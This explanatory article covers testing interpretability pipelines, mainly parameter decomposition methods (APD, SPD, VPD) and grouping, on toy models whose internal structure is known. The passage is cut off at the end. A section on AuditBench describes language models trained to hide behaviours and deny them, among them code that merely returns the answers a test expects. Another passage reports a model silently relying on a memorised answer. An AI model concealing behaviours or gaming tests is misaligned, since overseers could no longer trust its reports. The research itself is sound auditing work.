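# Testing interpretability pipelines on toy models with known ground truth, one stage at a time

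## What an interpretability pipeline does and what "known ground truth" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody knows beforehand what any of them will be for. Researchers therefore have to take the trained network apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the descriptions are right.

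Many interpretability methods now work as a pipeline. One program breaks the network into small parts, another groups the parts into larger units, and a person or a language model describes the result in words. Checking that description is the difficult step, because nobody has a known correct description of a large language model to compare it with. Researchers therefore also run their pipelines on toy models, which are small networks that they build or train so that they can state the internal structure in advance. A toy model's ground truth is the independently established account of which mechanisms it contains, where a mechanism is a part of the network's computation that is used on some inputs and not on others.

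### Weights, activations and rank-one matrices

A network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. A typical layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix, and passes the result through a simple function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. A neuron is a single entry in a vector of activations.

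Neurons are often the wrong parts of a network to study, even though they seem the obvious choice. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads, the larger units that move information between positions in a text, do the same. One explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features occur at once, but it means that a single neuron helps represent many features.

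Parameter decomposition, the main example below, looks for parts in a model's weights. Its smallest unit is a rank-one matrix, the outer product u vᵀ of two vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by an input x gives u(vᵀx), which is the vector u scaled by how much of the direction v the input contains.

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix equals aaᵀ + bbᵀ for any two perpendicular unit vectors a and b. Parameter decomposition therefore needs another criterion to pick out the right parts. It uses ablation, which means removing a part, fully or partly, and checking whether the output changes.

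Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out what the parts must satisfy. They must add up to the original weights:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Here c indexes the subcomponents, which are the rank-one parts of one weight matrix. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition. The network should need only a few of them on any given input, and removing any combination of the others, by any amount, must not change the output.

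The phrase "in any combination" matters because two parts can push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both looks harmless while removing either one alone does not. Under the strict rule, both count as needed. The parts must also be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single part and trivially meet every other requirement. Restricting the parts to rank one provides most of that simplicity, though apparently not all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some of their subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations.

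### From target network to described components

The pipeline starts from a target network, the trained network someone wants to understand. Each later stage works on the output of the previous one.

| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition into subcomponents | The target network's weight matrices and a large sample of inputs | A list of rank-one subcomponents for each matrix |
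| Causal importance | The network's activations on one input | A number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent on that input |
| Affinity | Causal importances over many inputs | A score for each pair of subcomponents |
| Grouping | The pairwise scores | Components: sets of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices |
| Description | Inputs on which a part matters | A short label in words |

The 2026 paper describes running the decomposition on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which just under 10,000 remained in use at the end of training. On average, the network needed 205 subcomponents at each position in a text, about 2 percent of those in use.

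Causal importance measures how much the network needs a subcomponent on a given input. At 0, any fraction of the subcomponent can be removed; at 0.95, up to 5%; at 1, none. Testing every ablation on every input would take too many runs, so a second neural network learns to predict the importances. During training, the program picks a multiplier m_c between the predicted importance and 1 for each subcomponent, rebuilds the matrix as Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, runs the altered network and penalises any change in its output. A separate penalty pushes the importances down, because otherwise the predictor could avoid the output penalty by predicting 1 for every subcomponent.

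The subcomponents and the importance predictor are trained in the same run, and each affects the other. For testing, they therefore belong together as one decomposition step with two different outputs, and the pipeline can be cleanly divided after that step.

A grouping step is necessary because many mechanisms do not fit into one rank-one matrix. The identity matrix above needs two subcomponents, and a mechanism that runs through several layers needs at least one in each matrix it uses. Subcomponents likely belong together if the network needs them on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues round each causal importance to 0 or 1 and count, for every pair of subcomponents, the text positions at which both are 1. This count, called co-activation, is one possible affinity, meaning a score of how strongly two subcomponents belong together. Their algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its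 own group and merges groups step by step, favoring short descriptions of what the network uses. A merged component counts as important wherever any of its members does.

To describe each subcomponent, the team collected up to 30 passages, each 41 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and centred on a place where the subcomponent mattered. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro used these passages and some statistics to write a label of about eight words. A label can be wrong even when the subcomponent itself is fine. The team found two subcomponents that respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels don't seem to reflect this.

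These labels describe single subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their grouping algorithm because they found the subcomponents readable enough without it. Grouping is therefore the least used step in the largest published application of the pipeline in this line of work.

### From APD to SPD to VPD

The grouping step is a later addition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which learned whole components directly. APD was computationally demanding because each component was as large as the entire network, and the user had to guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the whole components with rank-one subcomponents and the guess with learned causal importances. SPD ablates by random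 amounts. adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the method of the 2026 paper, adds ablations optimised to do as much damage as possible, along with an explicit grouping algorithm. Later work on the approach includes *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026).

SPD reduced the compute needed for decomposition by leaving the grouping of subcomponents to a later step. The SPD paper acknowledges that it left this grouping implicit on its toy models, where the correct groups were already known. Its results on those models are therefore evidence about the decomposition step but not about any grouping algorithm, because the known groups were used in place of one.

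### Three ways of knowing the truth

The value of a toy-model result depends on how researchers know what the model contains. The source of that knowledge differs a good deal between published models.

Ground truth is most certain when someone has written the network's weights. Braun and colleagues included one such network in their APD experiments, a small hand-coded one that computes a gated trigonometric function. Writing weights by hand soon becomes laborious, so Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated the job with a compiler. It translates a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each operation in the program becomes a block of attention or of neurons, and each variable gets dimensions that no other variable shares. For example, one compiled network computes what fraction of the letters so far are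 "x", and its layers communicate through 14 named dimensions.

Unless the compiler has a bug, we know what such weights compute, but it can still be unclear how many mechanisms they contain. Tracr merges consecutive operations that act on each position separately, so two steps in the program may become a single block in the network. A tester has to decide beforehand whether to expect one mechanism or two.

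The larger drawback is that Tracr networks are unrealistic. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Superposition is one of the main difficulties that decomposition methods exist to handle, so these networks leave it untested. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

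Gupta and colleagues try to restore realism by training a new network while forcing a known structure on it. They take a program with known steps and assign each step to a particular attention head or layer of neurons. During training they run the network on one input, swap in the activations that an assigned part had on a different input, and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's output would under the same swap. This existing technique, called interchange intervention training, did not swap activations in parts without an assigned step, so those parts could still do other computation that affected the output. The stricter version by Gupta and colleagues swaps those activations too and penalises any departure from the correct answer. They trained the 16 main models in the resulting collection of 86 transformers until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every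 validation example.

This is good evidence, but it is weaker than having written the weights. It covers only the task's inputs, and according to the paper, unassigned parts may behave differently on other inputs. The known structure also goes no finer than whole heads and layers of neurons. It shows which head performs a step but not how the weights inside that head divide up, which is the information a parameter decomposition would most need.

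A model can also drift from its intended structure during training and still perform well. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, rewarding it both for correct output and for matching the original network layer by layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect match in direction. It seems to have encoded the target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position, so the compiler's annotations no longer described it exactly.

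Most of the toy models in the parameter-decomposition papers have weaker support than either of these. Researchers trained them in the ordinary way on a task they chose, then inferred the mechanisms from the task. The simplest example is a network that compresses five input features, few of them present at a time, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix W. When only one feature is present, keeping its column and setting the others to zero gives almost the same output. The five matrices made this way add up to W, and each has rank one. Braun and colleagues conclude that these matrices are "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth.

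The caution in that wording is justified because the argument relies on the same properties that APD's training objective rewards: the parts sum to the weights, few are used at once, and each is simple. APD's recovery of the one-column matrices shows that the optimiser found what the objective rewards. It is much weaker evidence that the objective rewards the right properties, although for a network this small it is hard to think of a better account.

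A mismatch is also harder to interpret when the ground truth rests on argument. If a method's result disagrees with the known structure of a compiled network, the method is wrong (leaving aside the question of how to count). If the truth rests on argument, the argument may be at fault instead, and researchers changed their minds about one such truth, for a toy model that approximates 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues thought the matrix that carries the neurons' results onward contained a separate mechanism for each function, in line with what APD found. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed SPD, were at first unsure whether to expect that or a single mechanism filling the whole matrix. SPD found the single mechanism, and they now attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen setting. They may well be right, since SPD's version seems to reproduce the network's computation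 more cleanly. But SPD's output helped settle what the truth was, so agreement with that truth cannot count as an independent success for SPD.

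## Why a single score for the whole pipeline misleads

The obvious way to test a pipeline on a toy model with known mechanisms is to run the whole pipeline and score the final result. The tester can compare the final components with the true mechanisms, or run the network with only the parts the pipeline marks as needed and check whether the network's output stays the same. The second method requires no ground truth, so researchers also use it on real language models.

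A single score for the whole pipeline can mislead whether it is good or bad. If the score is bad, the tester doesn't know which stage failed. If it is good, one stage may have corrected another's error, a person may have done one of the stages by hand, or the pipeline may have reproduced the network's output with a wrong account of how the network produces it.

### A bad score does not locate the fault

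In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. The matrix passes the two-dimensional activations on unchanged. The resulting network has six mechanisms. Five are rank-one mechanisms, one for each feature. The sixth is the identity matrix, which takes two subcomponents to represent and which the network needs whichever feature is present.

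Suppose a pipeline returns seven components for this network, recovering five of the six mechanisms but leaving the two halves of the identity matrix separate. The decomposition may have been perfect, and the grouping algorithm may have required too much evidence before merging anything. Or the importance predictor may have wrongly marked one half as unneeded on most inputs, and the grouping algorithm, given those predictions, correctly kept apart two subcomponents that seemed largely unrelated. Both failures produce the same components, so the tester can't tell from the score whether to adjust the grouping or retrain the importance predictor.

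You also can't tell from a percentage which stage made the errors. If a pipeline recovers 60% of the mechanisms, the decomposition stage may have got 60% right and the grouping stage 100%, or the reverse. Or each stage may have got about 77% right, if their errors are independent (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6).

A single score makes it easy to blame the wrong stage. In the toy model that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD should split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that all belong to one large mechanism. When the penalty on causal importance is too high, SPD instead produces about 100, roughly one for each input feature. If a pipeline ended with those subcomponents still separate, most people would suspect the grouping step, since its job is to join them, but the cause would be the penalty set too high in the decomposition's training objective.

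The reference answers can also be wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system in which a language model describes the parts of a circuit (the subset of a network's parts that carries out one task) and then groups them. They scored it against descriptions that human researchers had published. One published description called an attention head a "previous-token head", but the system's experiments did not consistently support this. When the team checked the head on 150 passages, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The system lost points for disagreeing with the published description, though it arguably deserved them.

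### One stage can repair another's error

Suppose the decomposition wrongly splits a true mechanism uvᵀ into uaᵀ and ubᵀ, where a + b = v. If the network needs both pieces on the same inputs, a grouping algorithm will probably merge them, and their sum is exactly uvᵀ. The final component is then correct even though the decomposition was wrong.

When the penalty on causal importance is too low, SPD finds several subcomponents for an input feature that should have only one. A grouping step might well merge them and hide the error. Anyone who used the subcomponents without grouping them, as was usual in the VPD work, would be working with the split pieces.

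The repair also works in only one direction, because an algorithm that can merge subcomponents but not divide them cannot fix one that mixes two mechanisms. An end-to-end score therefore drops when the decomposition splits too little but not when it splits too much, so a researcher who tunes the decomposition on that score may end up with far too many pieces without noticing.

The best evidence that parts of an interpretation learn to compensate for each other's errors comes from an experiment in the VPD paper's appendix. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are simple replacements for a network's layers of neurons. A transcoder takes a layer's input activations and predicts the layer's output using a small number of active units. The team replaced all four such layers in their language model with transcoders and trained them end to end, so the only training objective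 was to match the original model's final output.

They did this under two conditions. In one, each transcoder received the activations the original model would have produced at that point. In the other, it received the altered model's activations, including any errors that earlier transcoders introduced. They then tested each set of transcoders under both conditions and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. The intact model's loss is 2.71.

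| Replacement | Increase in loss, original activations | Increase in loss, activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

These transcoders do well only in the condition they were trained for, whereas a transcoder that computed the same function as the layer it replaces would do about equally well in both. Bushnaq and colleagues say the transcoders learned a "compensatory strategy". A transcoder trained only on activations that contain errors can lower the final loss by undoing those errors. When it receives clean activations, it still makes the corrections, which then make the result worse.

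A lack of training on faulty activations may help explain the failure in the other direction, but it is probably not the only cause. The team also trained transcoders one layer at a time, again only on original activations. Inserting all four of these together raised the loss by only 0.56 to 0.99, far less than inserting the jointly trained ones did. Joint training seems to have made the transcoders depend on each other even when each one received clean input, presumably because one can offset another's error in the final output.

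A tester who looked only at results where training and test conditions matched would have preferred transcoders, the compensating method. Transcoders trained and tested on original activations increased loss by 0.23 with 16 active units per layer, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The target in this experiment is the 67-million-parameter language model, which has no known ground truth. The results therefore can't show that VPD's subcomponents are the right ones, though they do show that the transcoders don't faithfully replace individual layers. The parallel with decomposition and grouping is also imperfect, because a grouping algorithm runs after the decomposition has finished and doesn't learn to correct it. In that pipeline, the compensation would come from the researcher, who adjusts the settings of both stages until the final score improves and may pick two settings whose errors cancel.

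### A stage done by hand has not been tested

In published pipelines, a person who knows the right answer often does a step in place of a program. In the toy-model results for SPD, for example, the researchers used the known groups instead of running a grouping algorithm. The scores that Bushnaq and colleagues report for the superposition models compare single subcomponents with single columns of a weight matrix. Any claim about larger structures depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the causal importances.

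The two-layer version of the 100-function model shows how much the result depends on that reading. Each function there uses neurons in both layers. A grouping algorithm would have to pair each of 100 subcomponents in the first layer's input matrix with its partner in the second layer, and collect the 50 subcomponents of the two output matrices into one component. The researchers did this themselves by sorting the subcomponents by input feature and observing that the 50 output subcomponents are active for every feature. They conclude that SPD "can identify mechanisms that span multiple layers". This slightly overstates the result, which shows that the causal importances contain the information a correct grouping would need, but not that an algorithm would find that grouping.

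Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD's explicit grouping algorithm in an appendix, which gives the cost function, the merging procedure and advice on choosing the main setting, but they report no test of the algorithm on a network with known mechanisms. In the introduction, they say that parameter decomposition has recovered known multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. But when SPD recovered such mechanisms, a person did the grouping.

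The VPD team compared whole components across decompositions trained from different random starting points. On average, a component's closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.32. This measures consistency rather than correctness, since an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. The score also combines two stages, finding subcomponents and grouping them into components. Single subcomponents, before any grouping, reach only 0.28, so the low score for components may have little to do with the grouping.

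The system that Haklay and colleagues built omits the first stage, finding the circuits. They use circuits that earlier researchers had found and state that they "assume access to the ground truth components". Their scores for description and grouping therefore apply to a pipeline whose first stage is perfect. This is a reasonable way to study the later stages, but the scores don't measure the accuracy of automated circuit analysis from start to finish.

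The models in a pipeline may also have memorised the answer during training. One test case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude Opus 4.1, which did the describing and grouping, could list the heads in this circuit and their published roles without running any experiments. It never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terminology. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

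The team then tried to measure how much this mattered by mixing the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the system was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, performance barely fell, which could mean that Claude relied on memory or that enough of the real signal remained. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by training a new toy model whose structure nobody has published.

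### The output can match while the account is wrong

Suppose a network copies two numbers, x₁ and x₂, only one of which is ever nonzero. Its weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, and its two mechanisms are e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). A pipeline could return aaᵀ and bbᵀ instead, where a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2. These also add up to the identity, so the reconstructed network gives the right output on every possible input. But each part has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with either true mechanism, and the network appears to need both parts on every input when it needs only one mechanism.

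A strict limit on how many parts may be active would rule out this mistake, but such limits don't always suffice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular decomposition method on artificial data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each artificial activation vector combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed the data about equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance. However, one had recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three had recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

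The same problem appears in VPD's case studies, where Bushnaq and colleagues looked for it. After "The princess lost", their language model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" and found a set of six. Running the network on those six alone raises the probability to 0.895. The six also make sense together, since some carry the femaleness of "princess" forward and the others detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. They even predict "her" when the sentence is about a lady instead of a princess.

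If the six subcomponents were the whole computation, it shouldn't matter how far the others are switched on. But when the team switched the others partly on in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the network's other tendencies, which the original model somehow keeps in check. A search that required robustness to such combinations kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst combination still lowered the probability to 0.443. The small set had also scored better than the original model, which was a warning sign because a faithful account of a network should reproduce its uncertainty.

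### What end-to-end tests are still needed for

The end-to-end test is still necessary. People who use an interpretability pipeline want its final output, and good scores for the individual stages don't guarantee that the output will be useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An investigator agent, also a language model, then tried to identify the behaviour using various tools. Several tools that did well in standalone tests failed to help the agent.

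One hidden behaviour was writing code that merely returns the answers a test expects. A sparse autoencoder correctly picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. On another behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Across the benchmark, it helped little. Improving the autoencoder's standalone score might therefore never help the agents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures a tool by how much it improves an agent's predictions, although it notes that gains on implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

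Sheshadri and colleagues still needed to test the tools separately from the agent. Running the full agent for every design decision was impractical, so they developed the tools using less demanding checks of whether the outputs were informative about the hidden behaviour. To explain the agent's failures, they also had to look at what the tools had given it.

Another reason to test the whole pipeline is that stages can each pass their own test and still fail together. Suppose a decomposition gives two unrelated subcomponents causal importances of 0.02 on inputs where the correct value is 0. A test of the decomposition would barely register this error. Suppose also that the grouping algorithm works perfectly when tested on importances of exactly 0 or 1. VPD's algorithm by default counts anything above 0.01 as important, so it would treat both subcomponents as important on every input and merge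 them. Such noise is plausible, because Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's subcomponents looked much more coherent once they ignored importances below 0.1.

How much the stages interact will vary. Inserting one of the four transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single increase is 0.52 to 0.76, so most of the joint damage here looks like the sum of the separate effects. Someone could have predicted that much from the separate scores, but only the joint test showed that the prediction would have been right.

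A pipeline needs both end-to-end tests, which measure whether the finished pipeline gives its users what they need, and stage tests, which measure whether a single step works correctly. With a toy model, a tester can connect the two by replacing a stage's output with the known correct output and seeing how much of the final error remains.

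## Choosing toy models that test the right thing

A toy model can test a stage only if the stage must do its job to succeed. If every mechanism in the model fits into a single subcomponent, a grouping algorithm can get a perfect score by merging nothing, so the score doesn't show whether it can group subcomponents correctly. Researchers should therefore start with the stage they want to test and the mistake it might make, then choose a toy model that would reveal that mistake.

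Most toy models for parameter decomposition come from the APD and SPD papers. For each of the main ones, the table gives the number of subcomponents in a correct decomposition and the number of components left after correct grouping. Where the two numbers are equal, no subcomponents need to be grouped.

| Model | Size | Subcomponents | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | 5 features, 2 hidden dimensions | 5 | 5 |
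| Superposition, large | 40 features, 10 hidden dimensions | 40 | 40 |
| Small, with identity matrix | as above | 5 + 2 | 6 |
| Large, with identity matrix | as above | 40 + 10 | 41 |
| Two-layer residual network | 100 features, 25 neurons per layer | 200 + 50 | 101 |
| Three-layer residual network | 102 features, 17 neurons per layer | 306 + 51 | 103 |
| Hand-coded gated functions | 4 functions, 10 neurons each | up to 24 | 4 |

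### The plain superposition model

The simplest network in the table computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x has one entry per feature. Most entries are zero, and the others are random numbers between 0 and 1. The matrix W maps the input to a smaller hidden layer, its transpose Wᵀ maps the hidden layer back to the input's original size, and the network is trained to reproduce its input. The expected mechanisms are the columns of W, one for each feature.

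This model tests whether a decomposition can find more parts than the hidden layer has dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, can't do this because, as Braun and colleagues point out, it finds no more parts than the rank of the matrix. That rank is two for the small network, so singular value decomposition can't recover the five mechanisms.

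In another respect, the model is too easy, because each mechanism has its own column of W and a program that merely cut W into columns would find the right answer. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, describe the model as having features in superposition but not circuits in superposition, because no weight belongs to two circuits. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes the same model as a set of tiny copying circuits in superposition. The two descriptions seem compatible, since the circuits share the hidden layer but not the weights.

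The smallest version can also be harder for a method than a larger one. In the small network, the five columns of W often form a regular pentagon. If each column has length 1, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the signal for two of the other features and subtracts 0.81 from the signal for the remaining two, before the bias and the ReLU reduce this interference. Braun and colleagues found APD very brittle at this size, which they attributed to the interference, so they also analysed the larger version. To get APD working on the small network, they had to change how it estimated a component's importance, and the change did not help on other models. A tester who uses only the small network, perhaps because it is easy to plot, could reject a method that works well at larger sizes.

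The plain model is nearly useless for testing grouping. It can catch an algorithm that merges far too much, but the features occur independently, so little in the data would cause a wrong merge. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two given features occur together on only 0.25% of inputs. A small change, using separate matrices for squeezing and expanding, would make the model more useful, because each feature would then have a subcomponent in both matrices and the grouping step would have to pair them.

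### Adding an identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues built the networks with an identity matrix, ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), to test a claim about feature splitting, the tendency of some decomposition methods to return ever finer parts as the user allows more of them. A layer that only passes on its input is a good test because a method prone to splitting could divide it without limit. SPD found two subcomponents of noticeable size in the small identity matrix and ten in the large one, as expected. APD failed to recover the mechanisms of this model.

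The identity matrix also tests the grouping step, which has to join two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the large one while leaving every column of W ungrouped. Since the identity matrix can be split into rank-one parts in many ways, the tester should sum the members of the merged group and compare the result with I.

The correct expectation is that the network needs the identity matrix whenever any feature is present, rather than on every input. When no feature is present, the hidden layer is zero and every subcomponent can be removed. With five features that are each present 5% of the time, this happens on 77% of inputs.

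The model therefore also tests how an algorithm handles components whose use overlaps. Whenever the network needs a column of W, it also needs the identity matrix, so an algorithm would wrongly merge them if it only checked whether the column ever appears without the identity. They should stay separate because the network often uses the identity without that column. Of the inputs that need the identity, about 22% also need a given column in the small network, compared with 6% in the large one, again assuming that each feature is present 5% of the time. The two are therefore harder to keep apart in the small network, but the large network is the harder test of whether an algorithm can assemble a big block.

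### Mechanisms that span layers

In both identity models, all the subcomponents that belong together come from one matrix. The residual networks add mechanisms that span several layers. Each layer of a residual network adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. Here that vector has 1,000 dimensions, and a fixed random embedding gives each input feature its own direction. The network learns to compute yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every feature, with half as many neurons as features. The one-layer version is the 100-function model discussed earlier, and the deeper versions spread similar computation over two or three layers.

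The correct grouping for the two-layer network is 100 pairs of subcomponents matched across the input matrices and one block of 50 from the output matrices. In the three-layer network, the pairs become triples and the block has 51 subcomponents. Because the embedding is random, cutting the input matrices into columns no longer gives the right subcomponents.

The block of 50 subcomponents contains 1,225 pairs that should be merged, while the cross-layer mechanisms contribute only 100. An algorithm that found the block and missed every cross-layer mechanism would still get 92% of the correct pairs. Anyone who uses this model to test grouping across layers should count the two kinds of pairs separately.

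These networks are also harder to decompose. APD mixed two functions in one component more often on the two-layer network than with a single layer, and it struggled with anything deeper. SPD recovered the expected structure in both networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that the results depended on the random starting point. To test grouping alone, a tester should therefore supply the expected subcomponents directly. Goodfire, the company that develops VPD, has used the published residual networks as a reference for comparing affinities.

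The expected block in the output matrices comes from an argument about what the network must be doing, and researchers have already revised that argument once. The hand-coded network avoids this weakness. Its input is a number x between 0 and 5, along with four control bits, each on 5% of the time. For each bit that is on, the network adds a different function of x to its output, made from a cosine, a sine and a constant. Braun and colleagues gave each function ten neurons of its own, usually spread over both layers, so they knew exactly which weights belonged to which function.

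A correct pipeline should return four components. The neurons for one function read only x and one control bit, and they all write to the same output. The ranks of the corresponding weights therefore limit each function to at most two subcomponents in each input matrix and one in each output matrix, or six across the two layers. The model is a good test of grouping because each mechanism has several parts and spans layers, and there is no large block that is nearly always in use. It is a weak test of superposition because no neuron serves two functions.

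Small changes to APD's settings led to very different results on this network, and Braun and colleagues describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked from many runs. Even in that decomposition, some output weights ended up in the wrong component. They suspect that hand-written weights may be part of the problem. The run log for SPD, *SPD paper report*, covers seven toy models, but not this one.

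### A ladder of increasing difficulty

Chrisman and colleagues ordered their toy models so that each adds a difficulty. Their method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), works on gradients instead of weights. For each input, it computes how small changes to the weights would move the output toward or away from the output for another, randomly chosen input. It then tries to rebuild each gradient from only a few of a small set of low-rank directions, called subnetworks. A subnetwork can span every matrix in the network, so L3D has no separate grouping step. The user sets the number of subnetworks and their rank in advance.

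| Task and network | What it adds | Expected subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input; 5 features, 2 hidden dimensions | Features overlap in the hidden layer | 5, rank one | 19% |
| Multiply the input by a fixed matrix A; 10 inputs, 5 hidden dimensions, 10 outputs | Mechanisms share weights | 10, rank one | 6.4% |
| The same kind of task with 30 inputs that occur in groups of five | Mechanisms have a higher rank | 6, rank five | Nearly the same at rank one as at rank five |
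| Square each input; 5 inputs, four hidden layers of 10 neurons | Several layers and a nonlinear function | 5, rank uncertain | 32% |

The second model fixes the main weakness of the plain superposition model. Every output mixes contributions from all ten inputs, so the weights leading to one output belong to ten mechanisms. L3D still found one subnetwork per input. Chrisman and colleagues also estimated the entries of A from the subnetworks, and their estimates correlated with the true values (r² = 0.92). The error was lower than on the supposedly easier first model, probably because features interfere less in a larger hidden layer.

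The third model is the most useful for testing a grouping step. Features 1 to 5 are always present or absent together, as are 6 to 10 and so on, so each group of five is a single mechanism. L3D recovered the groups when Chrisman and colleagues gave it eight subnetworks for the six expected mechanisms, and two went unused. Without the spare subnetworks, training often got stuck in a poor solution. The result doesn't confirm the expected rank, because rank-one subnetworks rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones.

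L3D's error rose to 32% on the fourth model, although it still found a recognisable path for each squared input. With only three subnetworks available, it represented three of the five inputs. Moving the weights far along one subnetwork also changed unrelated outputs, though those changes stayed comparatively small.

Chrisman and colleagues blame much of the error on a setting they kept the same for every model, which let each input use an average of 10% of the available subnetworks, or half a subnetwork when there are five. But the first model also had five subnetworks, the same setting and equally rare features, and its error was 19%, so the setting alone doesn't explain why the fourth model did so much worse.

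We can't tell from this series what the other cause was, because the fourth model introduces extra layers, a different activation function and negative inputs at once. Its ground truth is also less certain, since Chrisman and colleagues expected five subnetworks but weren't sure what rank they should have. A better series would change one property at a time, for example by testing a model that squares its inputs with one hidden layer before testing one with four.

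### Toy models built for one failure

A tester who suspects a particular failure can build a toy model to provoke it. For example, parameter decomposition might miss redundant mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms push an attention head toward the same token, and either is enough to make it attend there almost completely. Removing one has almost no effect, so the penalty on causal importance favours marking it as unneeded, and the decomposition reports only one of the two.

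*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) includes a toy model with redundant mechanisms of this sort. The decomposition missed many of the toy model's attention subcomponents, and their equivalents were in the remainder, the part of the weights that the recovered subcomponents don't account for. The toy model served as a positive control for a search for hidden redundancy in decompositions of larger models. Finding none in a larger model is stronger evidence of its absence if the same search has already found redundancy that was deliberately built into a toy model.

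Other failures have no toy model yet. One hope for parameter decomposition is that it can separate a network's intended computation from the interference caused by overlapping directions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested this against a ground truth with a known interference component. The plain superposition model contains plenty of interference, as the pentagon shows, but the expected answer includes it in the columns of W rather than as a separate component.

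### Writing the answer down first

Before running the pipeline, the tester should write down the expected subcomponents for each matrix, the groups they form, and the inputs on which the network needs each one. Otherwise the tester can easily find a good reason for any result.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) shows the value of predicting a toy model's mechanism, and what happens when part of the prediction is missing. Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two attention layers on sequences in which a special token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the first appearance, which we call the target token. In the first layer, the target token should attend to the special token before it. In the second, the final special token should attend to the target token and copy it.

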